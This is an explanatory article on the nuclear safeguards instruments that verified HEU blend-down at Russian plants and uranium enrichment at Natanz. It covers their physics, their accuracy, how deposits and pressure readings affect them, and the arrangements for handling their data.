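Correct readings on all three pipes would not have proved that HEU was being blended. The operator could have sent HEU past its meter and back into storage while feeding the product pipe with 4 percent uranium straight from the centrifuges. If he matched the flows carefully, every meter would still have shown the right number. The American instruments therefore also had to show that the three pipes were connected and that the HEU gas was going into the product.

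The flow monitor could do this with equipment it already had, because some fission products live long enough to travel through the tee. But the 20-second shutter pattern would be lost on the way. Gas moving at 0.1 meters per second takes 100 seconds to travel 10 meters, and by then the gamma emission from a fission has fallen to about 2 percent of its starting value. Mixing at the tee also blurs the pattern, and the faster product stream spreads the fission products over a longer stretch of pipe.

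So Oak Ridge added a much slower pattern to the HEU shutter, which opened and closed as usual for 10 minutes and then stayed closed for 10 minutes. Fission products built up in the product pipe during one half of the cycle and died away during the other, so the signal to look for in the pipe's detectors was a rise and fall every 20 minutes.

The software was designed to exclude anything other than the gas that could produce such a rise and fall. The product detectors could be close enough to the HEU shutter to register its motion directly, so the test used only counts taken while all three shutters were closed. The software averaged these into one value per minute, then added together the values from the same minute of each 20-minute cycle (minutes 1, 21, 41 and so on). This left 20 points, one for each minute of the cycle. Any real pattern stood out more clearly as more cycles were added.

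The software then ran two statistical tests. The first checked whether the 20 points varied more than random counting noise would explain. The second fitted a square wave, 10 minutes high and 10 minutes low, with an adjustable delay, and measured how much of the variation the wave accounted for. The software multiplied the two confidence levels and reported the product, along with the height of the step in counts.

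Tracing confidence at Seversk ranged from 65 to 99 percent. Because this figure is the product of the individual tests' confidences, a value of 65 percent could mean that each test came out at about 81 percent. Even 81 percent is weak evidence by the usual standards of statistics, and a monitor who saw only one such reading would have little reason to be sure. Uckan and colleagues nonetheless treat the whole range as confirming that the HEU was being blended. The high readings support this conclusion, but the paper gives only the range, not how often the low values occurred or how long the software had been averaging when they did.

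The test also could not show that all of the HEU went into the product. If the operator drew off a third of it between the shutter and the tee, the rest would still carry the 20-minute pattern, and with enough counting the confidence level could still be high. A monitor who tracked the height of the step over time might notice it drop, but a weakening californium source would have the same effect. For quantities, the Americans had to rely on the flow and enrichment readings and the mass balance at the tee.

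### Why Seversk needed wider pipes

The blendstock pipe was the hardest to measure because it held little uranium-235. By the gas law, a meter of 10-centimeter pipe at 55 Torr holds only about 0.08 grams when the gas is enriched to 1.5 percent. The HEU pipe holds nearly 50 times as much.

A weak signal costs a great deal of time. If the detectors register N_s signal counts a second on top of N_b background counts, then after t seconds the signal has grown to N_s × t, while the random scatter in the background has grown only as the square root of N_b × t. To reach a given level of confidence, the meter therefore needs a time

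τ ∝ N_b / N_s²

Halving the background halves the measurement time, but doubling the signal cuts it to a quarter. If two pipes differed only in signal, the one with a fiftieth of the signal would need about 2,500 times as long.

At Seversk the meter had to produce a result with more than 90 percent confidence in less time than the blending process ran. The plant fitted 20-centimeter pipes, which hold four times as much gas as 10-centimeter ones, and this alone would shorten the measurement sixteenfold. The wider pipes also helped because the gas moves more slowly, so it spends longer among the neutrons, and because more of the fission fragments stop in the gas before they reach the wall. By the 1999 formula, about two-thirds of the fragments stop in the gas in a 20-centimeter pipe at 55 Torr, compared with less than half in a 10-centimeter pipe.

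But in a wider pipe the neutrons have more space to fill and the detectors are further from the middle of the gas, so the real gain was surely smaller than these figures. Oak Ridge partly made up for this by fitting four pairs of detectors around the wide pipes, instead of the four single detectors used on the narrow ones.

Zelenogorsk did without any of this. *Blend Down Monitoring System Fissile Mass Flow Monitor Implementation* (Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues, 2005) describes an installation there with 10-centimeter pipes on all three legs, the same californium, and a radiation limit of 0.3 millirem an hour at one meter, much stricter than at Seversk. The specified gas speeds in the two low-enriched pipes went up to 5 meters per second, compared with 1 meter per second in the wide pipes at Seversk. The promised accuracy was the same 25 percent, so the measurement was still usable with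 narrow pipes. They made it slower to settle, which was acceptable where the blending ran long enough.

### Measuring enrichment

The Los Alamos instrument measured the uranium-235 and the total uranium in the gas at the same time, then divided the first by the second.

Uranium-235 emits 186 keV gamma rays as it decays. A detector on the pipe counted them without needing neutrons, and the count rose with the amount of uranium-235 in front of the detector. But the count alone was not enough to determine the enrichment. Gas enriched to 4 percent at 55 Torr emits as many of these gamma rays as gas enriched to 2 percent at 110 Torr, so an operator could change the reading by changing the pressure.

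The instrument corrected for this by measuring how dense the gas was. On the far side of the pipe from the detector was a small source of cobalt-57, which emits gamma rays of 122 keV. That energy is just above a threshold, at about 116 keV, where uranium atoms suddenly begin to absorb gamma rays much more strongly. The more uranium there was in the pipe, the fewer of the cobalt gamma rays got through. Absorption follows an exponential law, so if I₀ is the count through the empty pipe and I is the count with gas in it, the amount of uranium is proportional to ln(I₀/I). The enrichment is then

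E = K × R / ln(I₀/I)

where R is the rate of 186 keV gamma rays from the gas and K is a calibration constant. If the pressure doubles, R doubles and so does the logarithm, and the enrichment comes out the same.

Because the cobalt source measured the density, the Americans did not have to trust the plant's pressure gauge, which belonged to the operator. Taking the density from the gauge would have been simpler. *New technology for transmission measurements in process pipes* says that, in general, an enrichment monitor needs both measurements to be independent of plant data.

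Both parts of the formula depended on a set of readings with the pipe empty. Some of the 186 keV gamma rays came from the room, and some could come from uranium stuck to the pipe wall, so the software had to subtract them. The wall and any deposit also absorbed some of the cobalt gamma rays, so I₀ had to be the count through that particular pipe. If a deposit built up later, the enrichment monitor would read too high until somebody emptied the pipe and repeated the readings, a problem the flow monitor did not have.

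March-Leuba and colleagues checked for deposits in 1998 on a test loop at an enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky. The empty pipe gave 0.47 counts a second at the start and between 0.49 and 0.59 during three later periods when it held no gas, and they concluded that no significant deposit had formed. However, the pipe was new and the trial lasted a few months, while the Russian installations were to run for years.

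They also checked for interference between the two instruments, because the flow monitor's californium was nearby and produced gamma rays. In the energy range that the enrichment monitor used, the californium added only a smooth background, which the software could subtract.

The enrichment readings followed the plant's own values well. The gas in the loop was enriched to about 1.55 percent for most of the trial, then fell to about 1.1 percent over a few days in June, and the monitor tracked the change. Most readings, each from at least two hours of counting, were within one standard deviation of the plant's figure. Changing the pressure from about 80 to about 230 Torr did not visibly change the readings, so the density correction worked over that range. A typing error in a configuration file stopped the computer from saving its data, and nearly two weeks of readings were lost before anyone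 corrected it.

The Russian tees ran at lower pressure than the test loop ever reached, and the density correction is most sensitive to error when the gas is thin. In *Effect of Temperature on Counting Measurements in a Uranium Enrichment Monitor*, Ianakiev, Alexandrov and colleagues (2006) studied a Los Alamos monitor that worked on the same principle. They found that an error of 0.1 percent in the count of transmitted gamma rays produces an error of about 3 percent in the enrichment. The error grows because the monitor calculates density from the gamma rays the gas absorbs, and the 30 to 1 ratio implies that the gas absorbs only about 3 percent of them.

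Suppose, in round numbers, that 1,000 gamma rays reach the detector through the empty pipe and 970 through the gas. If the electronics drift by 0.1 percent and record 969, the gas seems to contain 3 percent more uranium than it does, and an enrichment of 90 percent reads as 87. Ianakiev and colleagues found that a change of 10°C in room temperature could shift the count by 0.4 percent. By the same arithmetic, 90 percent would read as about 80, and 4 percent as about 3.5. They traced the problem to the way the electronics handled gamma rays arriving close together, and used a specially designed amplifier to steady the count.

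March-Leuba and colleagues had seen no temperature effect when they heated and cooled the pipe at Paducah. But the gas there was up to five times as dense as at Seversk and absorbed a larger share of the beam, so a small drift in the electronics would have affected the measurement less.

Errors of that size would not have spoiled the Russian measurement. Uranium measured at 80 percent is still clearly HEU and not blendstock. On the product pipe, a reading of 3.5 percent instead of 4 would be a bigger problem, because the reading would also drop like that if some of the HEU were missing.

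The cobalt in the sources has a half-life of 272 days, so it loses about a quarter of a percent of its strength every day. If uncorrected, one day's loss would shift the enrichment reading by about 8 percent, so the calculation had to allow for the decay continuously. Technicians also had to enter the plant to replace the sources, which the paper on process pipes calls "a major effort". The same paper describes an X-ray tube that does the same job without a radioactive source.

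Los Alamos also tried a different way of measuring the total uranium, with its Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor, which IAEA inspectors used at the Portsmouth plant from December 1997 to October 1998. Like the blend-down monitor, it counted gamma rays from uranium-235. *IAEA Verification Experiment at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* explains that, to measure the total uranium, the monitor used cobalt-57 to make the uranium give off X-rays at 98 keV and counted those. This avoided having to detect a small loss from a bright beam, but it required a germanium detector, which has to be kept very cold, so the monitor came with a mechanical cooler.

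### How closely the readings matched the plant's

The best evidence of how the flow monitor performed in service comes from Seversk. The third column of the table is calculated from the gas law at 300 kelvin, and the other columns are from Uckan and colleagues.

| Pipe at Seversk | Pressure (Torr) | Uranium-235 per meter (g) | Specified gas speed (m/s) | Difference from plant's flow figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
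| HEU, 10 cm | 44 | 3.9 | 0.06–0.12 | 1.5% |
| Blendstock, 20 cm | 55 | 0.33 | 0.4–1.0 | 8.8% |
| Product, 20 cm | 55 | 0.88 | 0.4–1.0 | 0.2% |

All three differences are far smaller than the 25 percent that the specification allowed. The largest, as expected, is on the pipe carrying the least uranium-235. If the plant's own figures balanced, errors of this size would leave the measured amounts of uranium-235 entering and leaving the tee within about 5 percent of each other. With that accuracy, the flow readings alone should have been enough to detect the theft of a third of the HEU, which would cause a 21 percent shortfall.

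There are reasons for caution about these numbers. They come from the instrument's builders, within months of its start in February 2005, and they are single values with no indication of how much the readings varied from day to day. The comparison was with the plant's own measurements, so it shows that two sets of instruments agreed. That agreement is stronger evidence if the Americans calibrated theirs independently. The 1999 paper describes a calibration from simulation and separate tests, but the Seversk report mentions only that the teams completed a calibration on site.

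The earlier record at Novouralsk is less clear. March-Leuba and colleagues wrote in July 1999 that the system there had been operating since 2 February and was "performing as expected". Two months later GAO told Congress that the same equipment had "not yet gone into routine operation". Both could be true, since the instruments could run and record before the two governments treated their readings as part of the monitoring. GAO thought that until the equipment was in routine use under the agreement, the Americans could not be highly confident in the origin of all the LEU they were buying.

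By mid-2005, the flow monitor at Seversk had run without a hardware failure or any maintenance. The radioactive sources were the parts most certain to need attention, and replacing them required someone to go back into the room.

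## How the online enrichment monitor works

The IAEA's online enrichment monitor (OLEM) counts the 186 keV gamma rays from uranium-235, as the American enrichment monitor in Russia did. The American instrument measured the amount of uranium in the pipe by sending a beam of gamma rays through the gas, whereas OLEM calculates it from the gas's pressure and temperature. OLEM is easier to maintain because it has no radioactive source to replace, but an error in the pressure figure will produce an error in the enrichment result.

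Each monitor measures the gas in a unit header, the pipe that collects gas from a group of cascades. *Modeling and Analysis Methods for an On-line Enrichment Monitor* (Smith, Jarman and colleagues, 2016) describes a large modern plant with perhaps six to ten such groups of about ten cascades each. Monitoring the product headers would take at most ten instruments, whereas monitoring every cascade's product pipe could take 100. A pump on the header also raises the gas pressure from a few Torr to a few tens of Torr, which puts more uranium in front of the detector. Operators are generally less secretive about the pressure after the pump.

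### From a count to an enrichment

The detector is a sodium iodide crystal mounted outside the pipe. Each gamma ray it absorbs produces a flash, and the brightness of the flash shows the ray's energy. Metal shielding blocks most of the radiation from the rest of the room. The software counts the flashes in a band of energies around 186 keV and subtracts the background, which is the count that would remain if the pipe held no gas.

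What is left is proportional to the amount of uranium-235 in view, which is the enrichment multiplied by the density of the gas. At these low pressures the density is very nearly proportional to pressure divided by absolute temperature, so

E = k × (R − B) × T / P

Here R is the count rate, B is the background, T is the temperature in kelvins, P is the pressure in Torr and k is a constant that depends on the pipe, the detector and the energy band. March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues (2016), in *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe*, measured k at Oak Ridge for a narrow steel pipe. Their result gives a k of about 0.052 in these units.

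Suppose such a pipe holds gas at 40 Torr and 300 kelvins, and the detector records 12 counts a second, 3 of them background. The table shows the separate effects of a 20 percent rise in pressure and a 20 percent rise in enrichment.

| Case | Pressure (Torr) | Total counts per second | Counts from the gas | Calculated enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 3.5% |
| Pressure up 20% | 48 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 3.5% |
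| Enrichment up 20% | 40 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 4.2% |

When the pressure rises, the pipe holds 20 percent more uranium of every kind, so the count from the gas rises by 20 percent and the enrichment stays the same. The total count rises by only 15 percent because the background does not change. In the last row, the pipe holds the same amount of uranium as at the start, but more of it is uranium-235, which would put the plant well over Iran's ceiling of 3.67 percent. The detector records 13.8 counts a second in both cases, so the pressure reading is needed to distinguish them.

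Temperature has a smaller effect, but the monitor still has to correct for it, using readings from sensors on the outside of the pipe. In the plant that Smith and colleagues simulated, the gas warmed from 312 to 346 kelvins while a cylinder filled. At constant pressure, that warming makes the gas about 10 percent less dense, so without the correction the enrichment would appear to fall by about 10 percent.

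Pressure is harder to measure from outside. The IAEA can install its own pressure sensor or fit a device that copies the signal from one of the operator's gauges. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Centrifuge Sentries* (2020) reports that the readings generally come from instruments the plant operators control. If such a gauge showed 48 Torr when the true pressure was 40, the monitor would report 3.5 percent enrichment for gas enriched to 4.2 percent. The American monitors in Russia did not have this weakness.

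The Los Alamos team was therefore working on a pressure sensor that clamps to the outside of the pipe. A pipe swells slightly when the pressure inside it rises, and a laser in an optical fiber can detect the stretching. By 2020 the sensor could measure pressure to about 5 percent, and the team wanted 1 percent or better. A 5 percent error would use up the whole margin between the product at Natanz and Iran's ceiling.

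A gauge that no one has tampered with can also cause errors, because it measures the total gas pressure in the pipe. UF6 reacts with traces of moisture to form hydrogen fluoride, a gas that contains no uranium. If hydrogen fluoride supplied 2 percent of the pressure, the monitor would overestimate the uranium by 2 percent and report an enrichment that was too low by the same proportion. March-Leuba and colleagues saw hydrogen fluoride slowly build up in their test loop, though not enough to affect the measurements. They could distinguish the two gases with an infrared instrument, which OLEM does not include.

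### Uranium on the pipe wall

The same reactions leave a solid uranium compound on the inside of the pipe, which gives off the same 186 keV gamma rays as the gas. At one operating plant that Smith and colleagues cite, the deposits grew by about 90 micrograms per square centimeter a year at first and about 50 a year later. Smith and colleagues treat 1,000 micrograms per square centimeter, perhaps 15 years' growth, as the top of the normal range. A layer that heavy is less than two thousandths of a millimeter thick, but if the gas is 3 percent enriched and at 40 Torr, the deposit supplies about 10 of the 35 counts a second in the 186 keV peak. Without a correction, the monitor would report an enrichment of 4.2 percent.

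The software finds the background from the pressure changes that occur when operators switch product cylinders. Operators collect the product by freezing it into a chilled cylinder. When they connect an empty one, the pressure in the header drops sharply, then climbs for hours as the cylinder fills. The count from the gas rises and falls with its density, while the count from the deposit stays the same.

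In the example above, the detector would record 5.25 counts a second at 10 Torr and 14.25 at 50 Torr if the temperature stayed constant. The extra 40 Torr adds 9 counts a second, or 0.225 for each Torr. At 10 Torr the gas therefore supplies 2.25 counts a second, and the other 3 are background. In practice, the software fits a straight line to many readings, such as the 60 ten-minute readings from a ten-hour filling. The line's value at zero density is the background, and its slope gives the enrichment.

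This works only if the enrichment stays constant while the pressure rises. If the enrichment rose too, the line would be steeper, and the software would underestimate the background and overestimate the enrichment. Some plants also have only small pressure swings, which makes the slope hard to determine.

Smith and colleagues considered several other corrections. The operator's own laboratory analyses could supply the true enrichment, but the IAEA would then depend on the operator for the number it was checking. Thorium-234, which builds up in old uranium, emits a 63 keV gamma ray that shows how much uranium-238 is on the wall, but the amount of uranium-235 would have to be inferred. A detector with a rotating slit could measure gas and deposit separately, but it would be heavier and less sensitive, and would have to be turned by hand. Smith and colleagues preferred the pressure method because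 it needed no extra equipment and could update the correction every few days or more often.

### Calibration, counting time and accuracy

The Oak Ridge tests took two weeks in August 2014. The engineers circulated gas at five enrichments, from natural uranium to 93.7 percent, and changed the pressure in steps. They calculated the constant from the 4.62 percent gas, measured at seven pressures, and checked it against the other four enrichments. The last column of this table applies that constant to their published count rates, with the density calculated from the gas law at 22°C.

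| True enrichment | Pressure (Torr) | Counts per second from the gas | Calculated enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71% | 48.5 | 2.15 | 0.68% |
| 2.97% | 42.5 | 8.03 | 2.91% |
| 4.62% | 45.6 | 13.84 | 4.68% |
| 6.00% | 57.0 | 20.70 | 5.60% |
| 93.7% | 14.9 | 90.58 | 93.8% |

March-Leuba and colleagues call the constant consistent across this range, and it is more than accurate enough to distinguish reactor fuel from weapons uranium. But the reading for the 6 percent gas is nearly 7 percent too low, and the pressure uncertainty of about 1 Torr explains less than 2 percent of that. A constant carried over from the laboratory might therefore not have been accurate enough to verify Iran's enrichment ceiling. In a plant, the IAEA can compare the monitor's readings with a laboratory analysis of the gas in that pipe, then use each pressure swing to check that the constant still holds.

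An energy band from 130 to 220 keV also takes in a weaker uranium-235 line at 143 keV. In the Oak Ridge tests, this band collected about 40 percent more counts, but also more background. The engineers could not widen it to include the strong X-rays near 100 keV. Uranium atoms emit those X-rays when gamma rays from uranium-235 knock out their electrons, so the signal depends on both the uranium-235 and the total uranium and is not simply proportional to either.

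The monitor also needs time to average out random variation. In the first case above, the detector collects about 7,200 counts in ten minutes, of which 5,400 come from the gas. The random scatter is roughly the square root of the total, or 85 counts. That is 1.6 percent of the gas counts, which gives a reading of 3.5 percent enrichment an uncertainty of about 0.06 percentage points. Over two hours the uncertainty shrinks to less than 0.02 points, and the ceiling is 0.17 points away. Smith and colleagues assumed a two-hour reporting period, with the final figure to be negotiated with the operators. If gas at 20 percent enrichment filled the pipe, the detector would record about 54 counts a second instead of 12, and the change would be obvious within seconds.

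The IAEA's targets for total error were 1 percent of the value for product, 2 percent for feed and 3 percent for tails. A forerunner of the monitor, built by Los Alamos, came close to these targets in a working plant. *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP*, a set of slides by the laboratory and Urenco, reports an accuracy "normally better than 1% relative", though some readings jumped.

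### Simulating the monitor

Engineers could not ask a commercial plant to let deposits build up in its pipes or leave cylinders beside the detector as a test, so the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State, where most of Smith's team worked, wrote a simulator called Virtual OLEM (VOLEM). The user chooses the enrichment, the pressure and temperature over time, and the thickness of the deposit. VOLEM calculates the gamma rays from the gas and from the deposit separately, scales each to the chosen conditions and adds them together. It then writes files in the format a real monitor produces and runs the monitor's own analysis software on them.

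Smith and colleagues compared the simulated count rates with measurements on a test loop at Oak Ridge. The simulated rates were 5 to 7 percent too low for gas at 0.71 and 6 percent enrichment, and about 30 percent too low at 0.2 percent enrichment. Smith and colleagues attributed the 30 percent gap mainly to an imperfect background correction in the measurements and small differences between the loop and the model.

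They then simulated filling 3,000 cylinders for each of eight combinations of enrichment and deposit. With a clean pipe or high pressure, the random error was well below the IAEA's targets. With a heavy deposit and low pressure, it might exceed them, especially for feed and tails, because any error in the background then has a larger effect. In the earlier example, a background error of 0.1 counts a second shifts the enrichment by about 1 percent of its value at 50 Torr and by more than 4 percent at 10 Torr. The simulations left out lasting errors, such as drift in the electronics or poor calibration, so they show the best the monitor could do.

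The simulator was most useful for unusual events. In one run the background suddenly rose tenfold, as it might if workers moved a uranium cylinder close to the detector. The software kept subtracting the old background, so it reported an enrichment that was too high, then briefly one that was too low, and took eight to ten hours to recover. In another run the deposit grew tenfold over five days. The calculated enrichment jumped every ten hours, with each new cylinder, although the true enrichment never changed. An inspector who saw either pattern without knowing its cause could wrongly suspect a violation.

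### What the earlier monitors reported

*A Gas-Phase UF6 Enrichment Monitor* (Strittmatter, 1982) describes an earlier Los Alamos instrument that measured enrichment through a pipe wall with a sodium iodide detector. Los Alamos installed one on a feed line at Oak Ridge's gaseous diffusion plant for a field test. The instrument was accurate to better than 1 percent for gas between 0.72 and 5.4 percent enriched. For gas enriched to 1 percent, it reached a precision of 0.74 percent in 1,000 seconds. But the gas in that measurement was at 700 Torr, close to atmospheric pressure. At 40 Torr the detector would have about a seventeenth as much uranium in view, and on counting statistics alone would need nearly five hours for the same precision.

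Centrifuge plants were harder still to monitor, because the gas leaving a cascade is thinner. The Continuous Enrichment Monitor (CEMO), which Britain developed for the IAEA, worked on product pipes at pressures from about 1 Torr to a few Torr. *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants* (Baker, Dekker and colleagues, 1994) describes how a single detector counted the 186 keV gamma rays from uranium-235 and measured how much of a beam of 22 keV X-rays from a cadmium-109 source the gas absorbed. Cables connected as many as eight detectors to a cabinet up to 100 meters away, which inspectors could seal. The detectors could go outside the cascade hall, where inspectors could reach them freely.

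Baker and colleagues, who all worked for Urenco, wanted inspectors to be able to use CEMO to confirm "on a go/no go basis" that a plant was making only low-enriched uranium. But its central unit calculated and displayed numerical values for the mass of uranium-235, the pressure, the enrichment and an upper limit three standard deviations above that enrichment, and it logged the data.

According to *New generation enrichment monitoring technology for gas centrifuge enrichment plants* (2008), a Los Alamos paper, the version the IAEA used could tell gas enriched to about 4 percent from gas enriched above 20 percent. The paper says CEMO was less useful and accurate because the density and pressure it measured were confidential plant information. The yes-or-no answer therefore reflected what operators would disclose as well as what the detector could do. Neither paper makes clear whether inspectors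 could read the enrichment figure on the version installed at plants.

A yes or no answer also suited an operator worried about false alarms. Baker and colleagues write that a mistaken warning would create a good deal of work for both sides and cast unwarranted doubt on the plant. They report that a trial model monitored eight cascades at Urenco's plant in Capenhurst, England, from July 1992, confirmed LEU whenever the cascades were running and detected the interruptions in the gas supply. They call its accuracy "extremely high" but give no figure.

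Deposits also interfered with the measurement at the eighth cascade. Engineers had fitted the detector before any UF6 entered the pipe, and after the plant started up, the deposit gave more than twice as strong a signal as the gas, so they had to adjust the calibration. In a short trial at Almelo in the Netherlands, CEMO measured the combined product of several cascades, and its readings scattered about as much as counting statistics predicted. The cadmium source was a continuing problem because it loses about 40 percent of its strength in a year, and every replacement meant another calibration.

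Inspectors at Capenhurst used the Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor (CHEM) during visits to the cascade halls rather than running it continuously. It had the kind of rotating slit that Smith and colleagues later considered for OLEM. Baker and colleagues complained that instruments of this kind needed liquid nitrogen and long measurements, and took a lot of time from inspectors and the staff who accompanied them.

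IAEA inspectors also used CHEM at Portsmouth, where the United States was diluting surplus weapons uranium and had invited the agency to check the work. Close, Johnson and colleagues, who wrote CHEM's operating procedures, trace the invitation to a directive President Clinton issued in September 1993. According to *IAEA Verification Experiment at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, CHEM measured the enrichment in a 20-centimeter pipe carrying HEU and a 7.6-centimeter pipe carrying LEU product.

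### Did OLEM come from the Russian monitors?

OLEM "was originally developed to monitor a U.S.-Russia HEU downblending agreement", according to *OLEM* (2016), a post by NNSA, the US Energy Department agency that handles nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. The IAEA's account, *On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Ely, Lebrun and colleagues, 2014), instead describes a system that draws on recent international research and on lessons from CEMO and CHEM, and does not mention Russia.

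The IAEA's version fits the record better. Smith and colleagues say that the agency began developing prototypes in 2011, through the US program that supports its safeguards work. By then the blend-down monitors had been running at Novouralsk for more than a decade. The new monitor also had to suit a large centrifuge plant, measuring many cascades to an accuracy of 1 percent while the pressure swung as cylinders filled. The method moved away from the Russian one too. *Fissile Flow and Enrichment Monitor for GCEP Advanced Safeguards Application* (2010), from Oak Ridge, describes an intermediate design for centrifuge plants. That design counted the 186 keV gamma rays with a sodium iodide detector and used no radioactive source, but it inferred the pressure and flow from the electricity the plant's pumps used.

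However, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, which built the two halves of the Russian system, also led the development of OLEM. José March-Leuba of Oak Ridge worked on the flow monitors in the 1990s, on the OLEM tests in 2014 and on the IAEA's account of the monitor's origins. CHEM, which the IAEA acknowledges as a predecessor, monitored the dilution of weapons uranium, but the uranium was American. The NNSA post may have merged these facts into one sentence. OLEM drew on people and experience from the Russian work, but the evidence does not support the claim that its designers first built it for Russia.

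### Natanz and other plants

The IAEA was already planning a monitor for ordinary centrifuge plants before the Iran deal. Massimo Aparo, who headed the agency's Iran task force, said the deal's requirements sped up the work. The IAEA installed the first monitor at Natanz in January 2016, shortly before the deal took effect. The agency said the monitor had a detector and sensors in sealed boxes around the pipe, a computer in a sealed cabinet, and batteries in case the power failed. Previously the agency had relied on samples, which could take three weeks or longer to analyze, mostly because the gas had to travel from Iran to laboratories in Austria.

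The monitor did not replace the samples entirely. Aparo said that laboratories could still give more precise results, and the agency planned to use both methods together. The announcement gives no accuracy figure for the monitor at Natanz. *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016), a conference paper by IAEA staff, reports that it was more precise than earlier online meters but also gives no figure. Both accounts come from the IAEA, which was using the equipment.

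The IAEA said in 2016 that it would gradually install the monitor in other countries and take fewer samples as a result. Lebrun and colleagues add that the monitor could measure feed, product and tails. Combined with weight or flow measurements, they say, this would let the IAEA keep a nearly continuous account of the uranium-235 entering and leaving a cascade hall. It is less clear how far the plan has gone. Ely, Chadwick and colleagues say in *A Next Generation On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) Prototype* (2023) that the IAEA has deployed the monitor in enrichment plants, but they do not list them. Natanz, where monitoring has since ended, is the best-documented case.

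### A detector that separates gas from deposit

Years of use confirmed that deposits were a problem. James Ely, a PNNL physicist who led the IAEA team that turned the Oak Ridge prototype into a finished product, says that deposits increase the uncertainty over time and that correcting for them takes expert analysts. PNNL's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026) describes his team's answer, the UF6 Gas Enrichment Sensor (UGES). It replaces OLEM's single detector with an array of small cadmium-zinc-telluride crystals, which measure gamma-ray energies more precisely than sodium iodide and work at room temperature. The crystals detect gamma rays from the pipe through two different collimators, metal shields whose openings determine which gamma rays reach the crystals.

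If one collimator admits relatively more radiation from the gas and the other relatively more from the wall, the two count rates are

R₁ = a₁G + b₁D
R₂ = a₂G + b₂D

where G is the signal from the gas, D is the signal from the deposit, and the four constants come from calibration. Two equations are enough to find both unknowns. Suppose that the first set of crystals sees all of both signals, and the second sees all of the deposit's signal but only half of the gas's. With 9 counts a second from the gas and 3 from the wall, the readings would be 12 and 7.5. The difference of 4.5 is half the gas signal, so the gas supplies 9. CHEM used the same idea with one detector and a slit that had to be turned. UGES makes both measurements at once, so it does not need a pressure swing or a constant enrichment to separate the two signals. The cost is that subtracting one noisy count from another adds to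 the random error, which makes the number and size of the crystals important. The gas density still has to come from somewhere, and two collimators do nothing to check the pressure gauge.

UGES weighs less than 30 pounds (14 kilograms), about half as much as OLEM. According to the 2023 paper, it measured gas and deposits separately in the laboratory, which could improve precision and shorten the analysis. In August 2025 Ely's team took UGES to the IAEA's Centre of Excellence for Safeguards and Non-Proliferation, also at Capenhurst. World Nuclear News' *IAEA Centre of Excellence launched at Capenhurst* describes the center as a decommissioned centrifuge plant that Urenco has brought back into use for testing and training.

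The test there takes months because deposits must build up in the pipes before it can show how well the device distinguishes them from the gas. In January 2026 PNNL described that work as still to come and reported no results from the center. Nuclear News' *IAEA, PNNL test new uranium enrichment monitor* (2026) says trials in a working plant would follow.

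## Who sees the data, and what the readings still reveal

In Russia and Iran, a computer near the pipe turned the detectors' raw counts into a few figures. The two sides had to agree who could read those figures, who could copy them, and whether the figures could leave the site.

### From the pipe to the analyst in Russia

Each detector on the Russian flow monitor had its own circuit board, which counted gamma rays every tenth of a second and sent the counts to a main computer in a cabinet. At Zelenogorsk, Uckan and colleagues put four detectors around each pipe, which together produced 2,400 counts a minute. Software they had described in 1999 reduced such counts to eight numbers per pipe per minute: the gas speed, the uranium-235 per meter, the fissile mass flow and a confidence level, each calculated from both running averages. The tracing test added two more numbers.

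The cabinet also held a keyboard, a status panel and a printer. Uckan and colleagues mention no connection between the cabinet and the outside world. *Technical solutions to nonproliferation challenges*, by an Oak Ridge program director, describes inspectors periodically downloading the data for analysis. The Americans could visit Zelenogorsk and Seversk at most six times a year. If they collected the data only in person, each download covered about two months, so they might not learn of a problem until two months after it began. If the cabinet kept every minute's output, each download held about two million numbers.

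Removing the data involved a form. In March 2002 a Russian delegation spent a week at Oak Ridge learning to install and run the Zelenogorsk equipment, and the training covered a "blend point check form, BP-1 for data removal". Since the Americans trained the Russians to use the form, plant staff probably took part in the removal, perhaps by signing for the data. Uckan and colleagues do not say what was on the form or whether the plant kept a copy of the data.

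The route for paper records is much better documented. *Implementation of U.S. Transparency Monitoring under the U.S./Russian HEU Purchase Agreement* (Mastal, Benton and Glaser, 1999) describes two kinds of Russian accounting form. US monitors read the first kind at the plant and made an inventory of the forms. Russia's atomic energy ministry then checked these forms for classified information and sent them to the US Energy Department within two months of the visit. The second kind contained what the ministry considered commercial secrets. The monitors could read these forms and copy the relevant figures by hand, but the forms stayed in the plant.

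American analysts checked the data they received for gaps and copying errors. They wrote their questions into instructions for the next team, which met to review the plant's history before it left. According to Mastal and colleagues, such experience also led the two governments to amend the annexes. Monitors at Seversk, for instance, learned during 1996 how the oxidation process worked, and that December the Americans obtained access to the component store and the right to use portable detectors. A Russian official could reasonably have concluded that what the Americans learned on one visit would help them ask for more access.

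### The 1999 dispute over the data

Russian officials were worried about how the United States would use the data, and GAO lists this among the reasons the equipment reached Novouralsk two years late. In February 1999 the US Embassy in Moscow reported that the two sides still disagreed over how the United States would remove and use the data, and over what to do if the meter readings didn't match the plant's own records.

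The equipment passed inspection that same month. The Russian nuclear regulator had required an acceptance committee with members from the ministry, the plant, the United States and the regulator itself (Mastal, Powell and colleagues, 2000, *Certification of U.S. Instrumentation in Russian Nuclear Processing Facilities*). The committee reviewed data from the monitors, radiation measurements and the plant's operating records, and on 2 February it accepted the system for continuous operation. So both governments had seen some of the output before they agreed what the Americans could do with it.

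GAO does not explain what the Russians feared, but their concern may have been commercial. Russia had suspended deliveries the previous August, partly over the price of the natural uranium component, and did not settle the matter until March 1999. A running record of how much each plant was blending could have helped the American side in such a negotiation.

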